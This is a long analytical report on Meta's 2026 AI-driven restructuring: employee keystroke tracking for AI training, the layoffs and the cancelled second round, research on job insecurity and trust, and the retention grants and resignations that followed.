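If so, the damage would be more likely to appear in the quality of the work. *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), by Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner, found this pattern among about 2,500 people hired through an online marketplace to label medical images. Workers told that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers labelled more images than those told nothing about the purpose. Workers told that their labels would be thrown away labelled about as many as the uninformed group, but less accurately. Labelling images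 is closer to Applied AI's work than counting letters is, and accuracy matters at Meta because training a model on a badly written test can make it behave badly. But the labelling was short, casual work by strangers, and Meta has published nothing about the quality of what its engineers produce.

The work at Meta was not meaningless in the experimenters' sense either, since nobody shredded it and executives considered it among the most important work in the company. For engineers who handed in one task after another and heard little about what became of them, it was closer to the pile of unread sheets. The engineer who enjoyed the work had found a purpose in it that did not depend on anyone's acknowledgement. Many others were troubled because they believed its purpose was to make them redundant, a situation the experiments did not test.

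### Recording keystrokes and clicks

On 21 April, a researcher at Meta told colleagues about the Model Capability Initiative, a tool that would record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes on the computers of employees in the United States. It would run on work-related apps and websites and occasionally take screenshots. According to Khaleej Times' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), which carried the Reuters story, Meta wanted examples of things its models did badly, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts. A spokesman, Andy Stone, promised that the company would not use the data to assess performance and that safeguards would protect "sensitive content", but he did not say what that included.

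Employees asked whether they could refuse the tracking. "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," Bosworth replied, in an exchange that Platformer obtained. When they worried that the tool would record their Gmail, he suggested avoiding personal email at work. Asked what kind of privacy review the project had passed, he answered, "the usual kind?" Staff in Europe were exempt because of privacy and labour laws there, and Orosz heard from engineers that data-protection rules had also kept the tool out of Britain.

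The petition against the tracking had more than 1,000 signatures by 18 May and reached 1,600 in June. The tool ran only in the United States, so the signatories were presumably a larger share of the people it affected than of Meta's whole staff.

Meta relaxed its tracking policy somewhat in early June. Stephane Kasriel, a vice president in its superintelligence unit, wrote that employees could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and apply for exemptions, according to a Reuters report that Orosz quotes. Recording remained the default, and Tech Brew noted in mid-June that it was mostly still on.

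Then, on 22 June, staff received a notice that employee data in 45,000 database tables had been exposed inside the company. The tables included private conversations and "people and performance data", according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. A Meta spokesperson said the company had no indication so far that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Meta paused the programme while it investigated, according to TechSpot's *Meta hits pause on AI training project after employee data became visible* (2026). Nobody knew how long the pause would last, Fadilpašić (2026) noted in *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees*.

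The timing suggests that Meta paused the recording because the data had leaked internally, not as a concession to employees, although Politis lists the pause with better office perks among the steps Meta took after the layoffs. Nine weeks of protest had won employees half-hour breaks from the recording, but Meta suspended it only after the leak. Some employees wrote on internal forums that the leak had confirmed what they had been warning about since April. The leak damaged Meta's credibility more than the original announcement had, because Stone had promised safeguards and at least one of them had failed.

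### Were employees training their replacements?

Employees could suspect this without leaked documents, because their own executives had described the goal. When Saba announced Applied AI in March, he wrote that agents would eventually do most of the work of building, testing and shipping Meta's products, while people monitored them. On 20 April Bosworth told staff that he envisaged agents that "primarily do the work" and improve by learning from the times a human had to step in. News of the tracking tool came the next day, and two days after that Meta confirmed that it would lay off a tenth of its staff.

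The two data programmes were also connected. Four employees told The Philadelphia Inquirer that Saba's unit would use the recordings to build AI tools. Other engineers contributed through their ordinary work. Mann reports in *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI* that the company asked thousands of them to use its own coding agent every day to improve its models. An employee could reasonably conclude that Meta was using whatever they did to learn how to do without them.

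The internal documents that Paul described in *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* support much of this. Meta also counts both cutting costs and producing training data as parts of Project OT. So employees were right that executives wanted agents to do much of the employees' work and were considering much smaller teams.

Employees had less reason to think that AI agents were nearly ready to replace them. Meta started the tracking only a month before the first wave of layoffs, far too late for the recordings to have produced agents that could do the work of the 8,000 people it laid off. Its existing agents were also falling short of executives' hopes. The people who did the most to train the models were those Meta had promised to spare in May, but it is unknown whether it would have spared them in November.

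In April, Stone had described the agents in friendlier terms, saying they would "help people complete everyday tasks". That description is consistent with the planning documents. If an agent helps one engineer do the work of two, the company can build twice as much or employ half as many engineers, and the training data is the same either way. Employees feared how executives would use the agents, and the 60% scenarios later showed that the fear had some basis.

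### The partial retreat

In a June memo, Zuckerberg admitted that the changes had "caused distress" and that the company had made mistakes, The Free Press Journal reported. Meta said it would cut the number of people reporting to each manager from as many as 50 to about 20, and it let engineers in Applied AI apply for other jobs at the company. By 25 June, it had also sent a memo, first reported by Business Insider, telling the people it had drafted that it would "defer to each individual's choice" about whether to help, according to The State of AI. Some engineers returned to their old teams.

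Meta has not released the number who stayed once they were free to go, which would help show whether people had objected more to the compulsion or to the work itself. Even that number would be hard to interpret, because some engineers no longer had the same team to go back to after the layoffs and the move to pods, and others had already left Meta. Orosz reports that one senior engineer resigned after getting a lower-paid offer from Google.

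On 16 June, Orosz wrote that things at Meta might still return to normal if the company soon undid the transfers and the tracking. Within ten days, Meta suspended the tracking and made work in Applied AI voluntary, but in August Orosz reported a wave of resignations.

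## Why calling off the second wave did not restore trust

On the morning of 20 May, Meta's remaining employees were at less risk of losing their jobs than they had been for two months, because the layoffs had happened and Zuckerberg had stopped planning for a second wave in November. The lower risk was not enough to restore trust. By August, engineers who had survived the layoffs were resigning, and the prospect of another round was part of the reason for at least one of them.

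Employees act on a threat of layoffs while it lasts, and some of what they do is hard to undo. They also learn something about the executives who planned the cuts and remember it after the plan changes.

### Waiting for 20 May

Employees read about the 10% layoff in the press 33 days before it happened, and Meta confirmed it 27 days before. During those weeks, employees knew that about 8,000 people would lose their jobs, but hardly anyone knew who. For each person laid off, roughly nine others spent the same weeks wondering and kept their jobs.

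Some employees thought their risk of being laid off was much higher than the average of one in ten. A long-serving infrastructure engineer told Orosz that they began looking for other jobs a few weeks before 20 May because they "figured I have a 50% chance of being let go". That estimate may have been reasonable, since the cuts fell unevenly and Reuters had reported in March that they might reach 20% or more. Meta also gave staff little information to correct it. According to TechSpot, the uncertainty fed suspicion that the push to automate work was also a plan to shrink the workforce.

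The engineer kept their job, but by then they had offers from Google and several start-ups. Before the layoff threat, leaving Meta would have meant weeks of interviews with no certain result. Now the engineer only had to compare those offers with their current job. Cancelling a future layoff makes staying at Meta somewhat more attractive, but people still have the offers they collected while they were afraid.

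In Britain, employers that plan to make at least 100 people redundant at one site must consult for 45 days before the first dismissals. The threat was therefore more personal there, because Meta had to tell people that their jobs were at risk. A few weeks later it "un-notified" many of them, as Orosz put it. This is the closest example at Meta to a clean case of a threat made and withdrawn, because the same people received both messages.

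Orosz writes that those on notice had "already started to look for jobs, obviously". The word "obviously" suggests that he partly inferred this, and he doesn't say how many people had their notices withdrawn or how many left. But he is very likely right, because someone who receives a formal warning has more reason to look for work than someone who reads that a tenth of the company will go, and the consultation period gives them time to look.

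### What employees thought Meta owed them

Organisational psychologists use the term *psychological contract* for what employees believe they and their employer owe each other. Denise Rousseau gave the idea its modern form in *Psychological and Implied Contracts in Organizations* (1989). Two employees with the same written terms may have different psychological contracts, and their employer may not know what either believes. A breach occurs when an employee concludes that the employer has not kept its side.

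Meta's employees may not have had a contract of this kind for the layoffs to breach. The company had cut more than 30,000 people since 2022, according to *Meta laid off 10% of its workforce* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), so they had little reason to expect a job for life.

Meta had, however, given reasons for its earlier layoffs. In 2022 the company had hired too many people, and Zuckerberg told staff, "I got this wrong, and I take responsibility for that." In 2025 he said he was removing low performers. An employee could conclude that their job was fairly safe as long as the business was healthy and their own work was good.

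Neither condition protected employees in 2026. Meta's first-quarter revenue was $56.3 billion, a third more than a year earlier, yet it laid off a tenth of its staff in May. A strong record could get an engineer drafted into writing training tasks. Quiroz-Gutierrez also noticed that Zuckerberg's tone had hardened. In his note on the day of the layoffs, he admitted no mistake except unclear communication and warned that "success isn't a given". If employees did believe in such a bargain, the first wave broke it, and calling off the second could not repair that.

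The abandoned plan did further damage in August, when employees learned from *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* how deep a cut executives had been willing to consider. Calling it off did not change what they had been willing to do. This would matter most to people who already doubted their leaders.

In *Trust and Breach of the Psychological Contract* (1996), Sandra Robinson followed 125 newly hired managers for two and a half years. Those who trusted their employer least when they joined were more likely to report a breach 18 months later, and they lost more trust after one. Many Meta employees already had little trust in the company. In spring 2023, only 26% of those surveyed said they were confident in its leadership, though many of them have since left.

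### What remains when a threat is lifted

The closest research comes from Whitehall II, a long-running study of the health of 10,308 civil servants in London. In the early 1990s the British government prepared to privatise one of the departments in the study, the Property Services Agency, which looked after public buildings. *Health Effects of Anticipation of Job Change and Non-employment* (1995), by Jane Ferrie and colleagues, examined how the prospect of this change affected the staff's health.

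The researchers already had questionnaires that 666 of the department's staff had filled in before the threat. Four years later, the same people answered again while waiting to find out whether they would change employer or lose their jobs. Their self-reported health had worsened compared with that of civil servants in the 19 other departments. Because the researchers had the earlier answers, they could rule out poorer health from the start as the explanation.

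The government later privatised the agency, so this study shows the harm of waiting but not what happens when the threat goes away. Ferrie and three colleagues came closer to studying that in *Effects of Chronic Job Insecurity and Change in Job Security* (2002). They asked 2,429 men and 931 women in 1995–96, and again in 1997–99, how secure they felt in their jobs.

People who had lost their sense of security reported worse health and more minor psychiatric symptoms than those who had felt secure both times, and people who had felt insecure both times were worst off. Those who had gone from insecure to secure, the group most like Meta's remaining staff after 20 May, still had some of the ill effects, mainly psychological ones.

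Unlike the earlier study, the 2002 study relied on how secure people felt, which is a weakness because an anxious person may both feel less secure and report more symptoms. Some people may also have felt more secure because they had changed jobs, not because their employer had dropped a plan.

Neither study measured trust. *No Security* (2002), by Magnus Sverke, Johnny Hellgren and Katharina Näswall, did examine it in a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many earlier studies. Job insecurity had a correlation of −0.50 with trust, where −1 would mean that one always falls as the other rises. Its correlation was −0.41 with job satisfaction and 0.28 with the intention to leave. These are only correlations, and distrust of management can itself make people feel insecure. But they suggest that employees who fear for their jobs are likely to lose trust in their employer before they leave.

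A more recent meta-analysis, *Cognitive and Affective Job Insecurity* (2018) by Lixin Jiang and Lindsey Lavaysse, separates the belief that one might lose a job from worry about losing it. Worry was more strongly related to most of the outcomes they examined. This helps explain why cancelling layoffs can disappoint executives. Employees have reason to think they are less likely to lose their jobs, but they may keep worrying.

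Findings about British civil servants in the 1990s apply only partly to engineers at Meta. Job security was a large part of what the civil service offered in return for modest pay, so a threat to that security took away much of what made the job worthwhile. Meta's engineers had accepted less security for far more money. They had savings and could easily find other work, so fear was more likely to make them resign than to cause years of poor health. Engineers on American work visas are an exception, because they generally have only 60 days to find a new sponsor after losing a job.

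The civil servants also lived with the threat for much longer. The Whitehall findings make it plausible that some harm at Meta outlasted the cancellation, but they can't show how much.

### "Other company-wide layoffs this year"

On 20 May, the day of the first wave, Zuckerberg wrote to employees that "we do not expect other company-wide layoffs this year", according to Paul (2026), in *Meta CEO tells employees he does not expect more company-wide layoffs*. Employees replied by quoting the words "company-wide" and "expect" back at him. "Things sometimes go 'unexpectedly,'" one of them wrote. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Meta Layoffs Leave Employees Wary Despite Zuckerberg’s Reassurance*, observed that they were reading the note like a contract clause.

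A careful reader had plenty to find:

- "Expect" makes the sentence a forecast, which can turn out wrong without anyone having lied.
- "Company-wide" leaves Meta free to cut single teams or divisions. It had already done so that year in Reality Labs, according to *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Said About Future Layoffs at Meta* (2026).
- "Layoffs" does not cover forced transfers or the dismissal of people whom Meta rates as poor performers, which were both part of Project OT.
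- "This year" ends on 31 December.

Much of the press dropped these qualifications. A headline from the Chinese technology site IT之家, *扎克伯格承诺Meta今年不会再裁员* (2026), says Zuckerberg promised that Meta would not lay anyone off again that year. Employees had good reason to take the qualifications seriously, because Meta's head of human resources had earlier declined to rule out further layoffs and said she did not know the company's ideal size.

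The wording is defensible because a chief executive who rules out layoffs completely may have to break his word, and a broken promise would do more damage than a cautious one. Zuckerberg made this argument in June, when he told staff that he was wary of overpromising while the world was changing "in ways that are out of our control", although the decision employees were worried about was in his control.

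Zuckerberg's forecast, which on 20 May covered a little over seven months, was also short for the decisions employees had to make. An engineer comparing Meta with a start-up has to consider shares that vest over three or four years, and Zuckerberg had offered no reassurance about most of that period.

His note also left out that he had called off planning for a second round hours earlier, a fact that might have given it more weight. It does not mention that Meta had ever planned one. Employees who had followed the press could guess that something had changed, but not that he had stopped a project already under way. To get credit for dropping the plan, he would have had to admit that it existed, two months after a Meta spokesperson had dismissed the first report of large cuts as speculative.

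### The June memo and the repairs

On 11 June Zuckerberg went further, writing in a memo that Meta had made mistakes in such complex changes and would "almost certainly make more" (quoted in Paul and Babu, 2026, *Zuckerberg says Meta made 'mistakes' in AI workforce shift*). He repeated that he expected no more company-wide layoffs that year and said Meta would try to find new roles for people it had reassigned to train AI models.

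He also explained that creating new roles had let Meta shrink its teams knowing that, where it got this wrong, it "could transfer some people back". Employees could take some comfort that the company had kept a way to reverse its errors. But this also meant that executives had cut teams expecting to get some of them wrong, and the 8,000 people who had lost their jobs were not among those Meta could transfer back.

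Whether an apology works depends partly on what people think went wrong. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Peter Kim and colleagues asked participants to judge a job applicant accused of mishandling a client's taxes in an earlier job. An apology restored more trust than a denial when the applicant was accused of not knowing the rules, but a denial worked better when the accusation was of deliberate wrongdoing, presumably because an apology confirmed that the applicant was dishonest.

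Zuckerberg apologised for errors of competence, saying that the changes were complex and that Meta had handled some of them badly. Many employees complained instead that their leaders had not been open with them about what AI was for. The memo did little to address this complaint, and the August revelations then gave them more evidence for it. In the experiment, strangers judged an applicant they would never work with, so the results can only suggest why the apology fell short.

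Some of the practical fixes matched employees' grievances better than others. Reducing the number of people under each manager from as many as 50 to about 20 addressed a real problem, but it was expensive. Applied AI's 6,500 employees would need 130 managers at 50 people each and 325 at 20 each. By September Meta was looking for more managers for its AI work, which suggests that it meant to make this change, or at least that it had found the flat structure unworkable.

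The remedies Tech Brew lists include better-stocked office kitchens and larger budgets for travel and events, which cost little by comparison. These may have made the office more pleasant, but they gave employees no reason to think their jobs were safer or that executives would be more candid next time.

Employees reacted worst to the large hackathon Zuckerberg announced for July. Facebook had a long tradition of these events, in which employees drop their usual work to build something together. One employee replied on an internal message board that they were fully occupied with keeping their team running and had no motivation to take part, according to IT之家, relaying a WIRED report. Another doubted that Meta still supported hackathon culture when it was laying off colleagues and asking those who remained to do more with less help. A third said they had taken part in earlier hackathons but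 had no capacity to spare while their team worked through one sprint after another.

These three comments show why a perk that used to work might stop working, though they are too few to represent employees as a whole. A hackathon relies on employees putting in extra effort out of enthusiasm. People who think their employer has broken its side of the bargain tend to withdraw that kind of effort first, because it is hard to require. The event was also partly for work on Meta's latest AI models, which some employees blamed for their troubles.

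In late July, two months after the layoffs, Meta began a public campaign with the slogan "we're betting on people". Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026) describes a video that contrasts Meta's optimism with the fear supposedly spread by its competitors. The "people" were Meta's users, shown with friends and family, so it would be unfair to judge the advertisement as a message to staff, although staff could see it too.

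In *‘Call us whatever the hell you want’*, Ana Babic Rosario, a marketing professor at the University of Denver, told Osmonbekov (2026) she thought Meta was inviting audiences to judge AI by the company's original identity "rather than its more recent reputation". That was hard for employees to do, because the recent reputation came largely from things that had happened at work.

### The lawsuit over medical leave

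A week before the campaign began, employees sued Meta over how it chose people for the May layoffs. According to The Next Web, the 26 plaintiffs allege that Meta's AI systems targeted workers on medical leave. Osmonbekov describes the claim somewhat more broadly, saying the plaintiffs allege that the layoffs fell disproportionately on workers on medical, parental or family leave.

These are allegations, and there are very few plaintiffs compared with the 8,000 people who lost their jobs. Testing whether the layoffs disproportionately affected people on leave would require comparing their share of those laid off with their share of all employees. Even a large difference would not by itself show that software caused it. Meta says that people, not AI, decide ratings and promotions, but this does not directly address how it chose whom to lay off.

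The suit can affect trust before any court rules on it. Employees who find the allegation believable may worry that taking leave will count against them in the next round of layoffs. Employees had heard similar complaints after the "low performer" cuts of 2025. Promises about future layoffs do little to reassure people who doubt that the company chose fairly in the last one.

### Postponed or given up?

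At a staff meeting on 2 July, Zuckerberg told employees that the reorganisation had not been as "clean" as it could have been and that executives had miscalculated its timing. Paul and Rozen report in *Exclusive-Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected* that he described conversations in January and February, when his "top people" feared that Meta would not adapt fast enough and executives were "super optimistic" about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. He said that agents had since improved more slowly than he had hoped and that the bets on the new structure "haven't come to fruition yet".

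He may have been honest, but his account was not very reassuring. A layoff cancelled because the technology is late may return when the technology arrives, whereas employees can stop worrying about one that executives cancelled because they decided it was a bad idea.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the reason for calling off layoffs can matter. In the example, 200 companies have planned a second round of layoffs. At half of them, the leaders still want the cuts and would at most postpone them, while at the other half, the leaders no longer believe in the cuts and would drop them. Employees can't tell which kind of company they work for, so they start by giving each a 50% chance.

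Suppose leaders who still want the cuts have a 50% chance of cancelling the second wave, perhaps because the timing is bad, while leaders who have lost faith have a 90% chance of cancelling it. Suppose also that, after cancelling, leaders who still want the cuts have an 80% chance of telling staff that AI agents are merely late, while those who have lost faith have a 30% chance of saying so.

| What employees have seen | Companies that would postpone | Companies that would give up | Chance that the cuts are only postponed |
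|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| The round is cancelled | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| It is cancelled, and leaders call the agents late | 40 | 27 | 60% |

The cancellation is good news, and it lowers the probability employees assign to a mere postponement from 50% to 36%. The explanation then raises it to 60%, because the leaders' reason for cancelling may not last. Employees are therefore reasonably more suspicious than they were before the cancellation.

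The result depends on how much more likely postponers are to blame the agents than leaders who have given up the cuts. With the numbers above, the explanation removes the benefit of the cancellation if postponers are at least 1.8 times as likely to give it. One could argue that they are not, because Meta was spending well over $100 billion on AI that year, and even a chief executive who had given up on further layoffs would have had to explain why the agents were behind schedule. If leaders who had given up the cuts gave the same explanation with probability 0.6 instead of 0.3, the chance that the cuts were only postponed would be 43%, and employees would still be somewhat reassured.

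Other evidence is mixed on whether Meta would revive the cuts. Meta said it had never worked out how many jobs the second wave would cut, so it had no finished plan to reschedule. The first wave had also made some of the savings that executives wanted. But the pods remained in use, and the human-resources publication People Matters concluded that the transformation was on hold, not abandoned. The Next Web reported that Zuckerberg, in an essay that summer, predicted abundant jobs across the economy but allowed that "company sizes may shrink". Employees of a large company could easily read that as a warning about their own jobs.

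In July Zuckerberg expected the benefits of AI to arrive in three to six months, or between early October and early January. If he was right, Meta's technical reason for waiting would disappear at about the same time as his forecast of no more layoffs expired.

Employees could also look to the company's record of large layoffs in every year from 2022 to 2026 except 2024. The infrastructure engineer who had put their own risk at 50% predicted that "surely Zuck will do another round in 2027." When a start-up founder later tried to recruit this engineer, the prospect of worrying about a layoff in early 2027 was part of the case for leaving.

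No second company-wide layoff at Meta appears to have become public by early December 2026, so Zuckerberg's forecast seems to have held. He does not appear to have made a similar forecast for 2027.

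## Who left, who stayed and what Meta paid to keep them

By mid-August, three months after the layoffs, Meta was offering some engineers who resigned between $400,000 and more than $1 million in shares to stay. Long-serving engineers told Orosz, who reported these retention grants, that Meta had not previously negotiated or made counteroffers when someone resigned.

The policy change suggests that Meta was losing people it badly wanted to keep. It doesn't show how many were leaving, or whether they left because of the layoffs, the transfers, fear of more layoffs or better pay elsewhere.

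### Weighing an offer

Engineers at Meta receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, in instalments over several years. Anyone who leaves forfeits their unvested shares, so a rival has to make up for those as well as the salary. Engineers deciding whether to leave also have to consider the chance of losing their job at Meta anyway, and how much they value choosing their own work.

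In an invented example, an engineer earns $700,000 a year at Meta and has an outside offer of $600,000. If Meta laid them off during the year, severance and pay from a new job started late would total $450,000. They would take $80,000 less a year to avoid work assigned by someone else. A retention grant of $400,000, vesting over three years, would add about $133,000 a year, but only while they kept their job, since companies usually cancel the unvested shares of people they lay off.

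| Chance of layoff | Work | Retention grant | Value of staying for a year | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Chosen | No | $675,000 | Stay |
| 50% | Chosen | No | $575,000 | Leave |
| 10% | Assigned | No | $595,000 | Leave |
| 10% | Assigned | Yes | $715,000 | Stay |
| 50% | Assigned | Yes | $562,000 | Leave |

Either a high risk of layoff or unwelcome work is enough to make this engineer leave for a lower-paying job. The grant would keep an engineer who dislikes the work but feels fairly safe. It would not keep one who also sees a high risk of layoff, because that engineer sees only an even chance of receiving the money. Meta would have to offer that engineer about $630,000 to stay. Fear of layoffs therefore makes it more expensive to retain people with shares, even if the layoffs never happen.

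### Two resignations

The infrastructure engineer who put their risk of losing their job at 50% was probably too pessimistic. Orosz reported in June that teams outside engineering had lost more than a tenth of their staff, but even the worst-hit teams he heard about lost no more than 40%. Still, a few interviews would have made sense even at a much lower risk, because looking for a job is a small burden compared with losing one.

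The engineer kept the job and wrote Orosz a list of reasons for and against staying. The reasons for staying were the people and systems they knew, the scale of the work, a fairly relaxed schedule and high pay. The reasons against were terrible morale, unmotivated teams that made it hard to get anything done, constant reorganisation, little confidence in directors and vice presidents, and the likelihood of more layoffs.

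After another reorganisation, the engineer had a supportive manager and turned down both Google and an AI start-up. A month later the engineer resigned, because the start-up's founder had spent more time with them, significantly raised the equity in the offer and persuaded them that they would matter there as a person.

Orosz concludes that "it all started with the layoffs", which is true of the engineer's job search. But the engineer refused both offers after the layoffs were over. One good manager was enough to keep them at Meta for a month without any grant. A better offer and a personal appeal then changed their mind, and the risk of another layoff was only one argument in that appeal.

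In the other case, Meta forced an engineer to transfer to AI training work. The engineer started interviewing and decided to take an offer from Google for less than their current pay.

When the engineer resigned, their new manager asked for some time and came back with a large grant vesting over three years. The engineer told Google about Meta's offer, Google outbid it, and the engineer left. They had been ready to leave for less, so Meta's offer only raised the amount Google paid. The engineer might have stayed if Google had refused to go higher, so the case doesn't prove that money was useless, but it shows that a counteroffer can become the starting point for the next bid.

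### What Meta offered, and to whom

Orosz talked to seven people who had received retention grants. All were staff (IC6) or principal (IC7) engineers, and they knew of no such offers to mid-level (IC4) or senior (IC5) engineers. He writes that most IC6 engineers who had resigned in the previous few weeks seemed to get one. This impression comes from a small group who knew about one another's cases or were willing to talk, and Meta has not published figures.

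The size of the grant depended on which other company had made the engineer an offer. Orosz confirmed one grant of $400,000 and one of $600,000 for people with offers from smaller AI start-ups. The grants above $1 million all went to engineers with offers from Anthropic or OpenAI. He says the grants generally vest over three years, but over four in the three Anthropic cases. A $1 million grant comes to about $333,000 a year over three years and $250,000 a year over four.

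Two of those three engineers refused the grant and joined Anthropic. The third accepted it, left for Anthropic a month later and forfeited the shares. All four engineers whose decisions are known, including the one who went to Google, left. Orosz does not report what the two engineers with start-up offers did. These cases don't show that the grants never work, because Orosz was writing about a wave of resignations, and someone who had taken $600,000 to stay would have had less reason to talk to a journalist.

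Meta could not easily match the appeal of shares in Anthropic and OpenAI. Orosz notes that both companies could equal Meta's total pay and that they let employees sell some of their shares before going public, which would probably happen within three to 12 months. Anthropic filed to go public in October, Fortune reported. An engineer who expected the AI companies' shares to rise steeply might not be very tempted by another $1 million from Meta.

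Meta's grants were large but not extraordinary for the industry. OpenAI had given retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. In March, two months before the layoffs, Meta had also granted its executives stock options that it described as retention tools. The Next Web (2026) reported that the last of these options would pay out only if the share price reached $3,727.12 by March 2031. The engineers' grants had no such condition and would still be worth something if the price fell.

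Meta was paying both severance and retention grants in the same summer. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), chief financial officer Susan Li put the severance costs of the May layoffs at $1.2 billion. That is $150,000 for each of the roughly 8,000 people laid off, well under half of the smallest retention grant that Orosz confirmed. The two groups weren't necessarily similar, since many of those laid off were not engineers, but some of the resignations that Meta was now paying to stop had begun with those layoffs.

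### A reward for resigning

When Meta refused to make counteroffers, employees had no reason to resign unless they meant to leave. Now resigning might get them several hundred thousand dollars, without proof of another job. Two of the engineers told Orosz that they gave notice without showing an offer letter, and that their director and human resources then offered them a grant.

A staff engineer (IC6) who would rather stay at Meta might have an outside offer that pays $100,000 a year less. Over three years, they would gain $400,000 if they resigned and Meta responded with a grant, but lose $300,000 if Meta let them go. Resigning is worth the risk if the chance of a grant is above 43%, and it would be higher than that if, as Orosz says, "most" who resign at IC6 get one. A mid-level engineer who tried this would probably just lose the job.

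The economists Fabien Postel-Vinay and Jean-Marc Robin analysed this problem in *To Match or Not to Match?* (2004). In their model, employees choose how hard to look for other jobs. A company that matches outside offers keeps some people it would otherwise lose, but it also gives everyone a reason to look harder, because each offer can raise their pay. Some companies therefore do better by committing never to match. Meta's old practice, intentionally or not, had the same advantage of giving employees less reason to seek outside offers.

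There is some sign that employees were learning the new rule. A Meta engineer who was interviewing elsewhere asked Orosz whether people needed to present an offer letter to get a grant. Orosz then published the answer and the grant amounts in a newsletter that software engineers read. This is only one inquiry, but it is the kind of early sign one would expect if employees were learning the rule.

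The grants may also have annoyed people who had not threatened to leave. A staff engineer who had put up with the spring without complaining got no extra shares, while a colleague who handed in a resignation could get $600,000 to stay. But no account from such an engineer has surfaced, and Meta presumably hoped the offers would stay private.

In Meta's defence, paying all its engineers to stay would have been expensive. By Orosz's count it had about 25,000, so giving each of them $400,000 would have cost $10 billion. Two hundred grants of $1 million would cost $200 million, and less if some recipients left early and forfeited their shares. A company that expects the wave of resignations to pass in a few months can reasonably decide to pay only those who are leaving. The risk is that it does this for so long that employees come to rely on the practice.

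### Do the best people leave first?

Engineers with the best outside offers risk the least by resigning, so one would expect them to leave first. Meta's retention grants are consistent with this, since it offered them to staff and principal engineers, with the largest going to those Anthropic and OpenAI wanted. However, Orosz's sources can't show whether these engineers resigned at a higher rate than junior ones, because he looked for people with retention grants, which Meta seems to have given only to senior engineers.

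*Voluntary Turnover and Job Performance* (1997), a study of ordinary resignations by Charlie Trevor, Barry Gerhart and John Boudreau, followed 5,143 salaried employees of a single company. The best and worst performers were more likely to quit than those in the middle. Salary growth made the most difference to the best performers. Few of them left if their salaries had grown quickly, and very many left if they had not.

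Losing both the strongest and the weakest performers is less damaging than losing only the strongest, and a company may even welcome the departure of the weakest. But the study suggests that pay strongly affects whether Meta's best engineers stay.

*Keeping Your Headcount When All About You Are Losing Theirs* (2008), by Trevor and Anthony Nyberg, compared the share of staff that companies laid off with the share who later quit. The companies had all applied for a place on Fortune magazine's list of the best employers. Voluntary turnover averaged 10.4% a year at those with no layoffs. A company that laid off 1% of its staff could expect a rate about 31% higher, or 13.6%, and one that laid off 10%, as Meta did, could expect about 15.5%.

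Among the 67,500 people who remained at Meta, the difference between 10.4% and 15.5% would be about 3,400 additional resignations in a year, or more than two for every five people laid off. This estimate is rough at best, because the study compares different companies, and those that lay people off are often in trouble, which is itself a reason to leave. Meta was highly profitable, so that reason did not apply. But it had also forced thousands of people to transfer, which the companies in the study presumably had not, and its engineers had unusually good job offers.

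In the study, laying off the first 1% of staff went with an increase of 3.2 percentage points in turnover, and laying off the next 9% added only 1.9. Employees apparently react much more to whether their company lays people off than to how many it lays off. If that held at Meta, the first wave caused most of the extra turnover, and Zuckerberg prevented comparatively little by calling off the second. However, the study did not look at layoffs that a company planned and then dropped.

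Trevor and Nyberg also found that layoffs led to fewer resignations at companies where employees had fair ways of raising complaints, and at those where benefits such as on-site childcare gave them a reason to stay. Meta had such benefits, but it had told its staff that they could not refuse the tracking or the transfers, and it relented only in June.

*Who Is Leaving and Why?* (2024), a newer study by Sima Sajjadiani, John Kammeyer-Mueller and Alan Benson, used the records of about a million employees of a large retailer and found that layoffs were followed by more resignations among the remaining employees, including good performers. Shop workers face a very different job market from AI engineers, but the result makes it less likely that the earlier finding was limited to companies competing to be the best employer.

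### Headcount and named departures

If resignations at Meta rose as much as Orosz believes, the increase should eventually show up in the headcount the company reports. But headcount is difficult to interpret because Meta doesn't report how many people resign, and a voluntary attrition rate for 2026 is hard to find.

Meta had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, 6% more than a year earlier (Meta, 2026). By the end of June its headcount had fallen by 3,393, even though it still included the roughly 8,000 people laid off in May (Meta's second-quarter results, 2026). So more than 3,393 other people must have left in the first half of the year, since Meta was also hiring. Some resigned, some were dismissed for poor performance and others lost their jobs in smaller cuts, such as those at Reality Labs.

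About two-thirds of the drop in headcount came in the second quarter. Li told investors that it was down 3% from the end of March, which is about 2,300 people.

The fall in headcount could be the start of a wave of resignations, but it could just as well be the result of less hiring. Trevor and Nyberg found an annual resignation rate of 10.4% in companies without layoffs. At that rate, Meta would normally lose and replace about 2,000 people a quarter. In April it had decided to leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. If it hired almost nobody, headcount would fall by nearly as much as it did, even without more resignations. Li's remarks suggest that Meta did hire, particularly AI specialists. If so, more people left than the net figure shows. Meta has not said how many people it hired, so the total number who left is unknown.

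The second quarter also ended too early, because most of the resignations Orosz described took place in July and August. Even the third-quarter headcount is a poor measure of them, because Meta expected most of the 8,000, but not all, to have dropped out of the total by the end of September. An uncertainty of 1,000 in how many had dropped out would equal half a normal quarter's resignations.

In 2025, before the restructuring, Meta was hiring 2.07 engineers for each one it lost, the venture capital firm SignalFire found, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's Quiet Edge in the AI Talent War*. That was close to OpenAI's 2.18 and well above Google's 1.17, but below Anthropic's 2.68. The ratio mostly reflects how fast a company is growing, but it does show that Meta's engineering workforce was not shrinking.

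Meta's AI specialists were a partial exception. Tom's Hardware's *Despite $2M salaries, Meta can't keep AI staff* repeats a June 2025 social media post in which someone reported hearing of about three people in one week whom Meta lost to OpenAI or Anthropic despite offers of more than $2 million a year. The post is hearsay, but it predates Project OT, so some of the movement to those companies in 2026 would probably have happened without the project.

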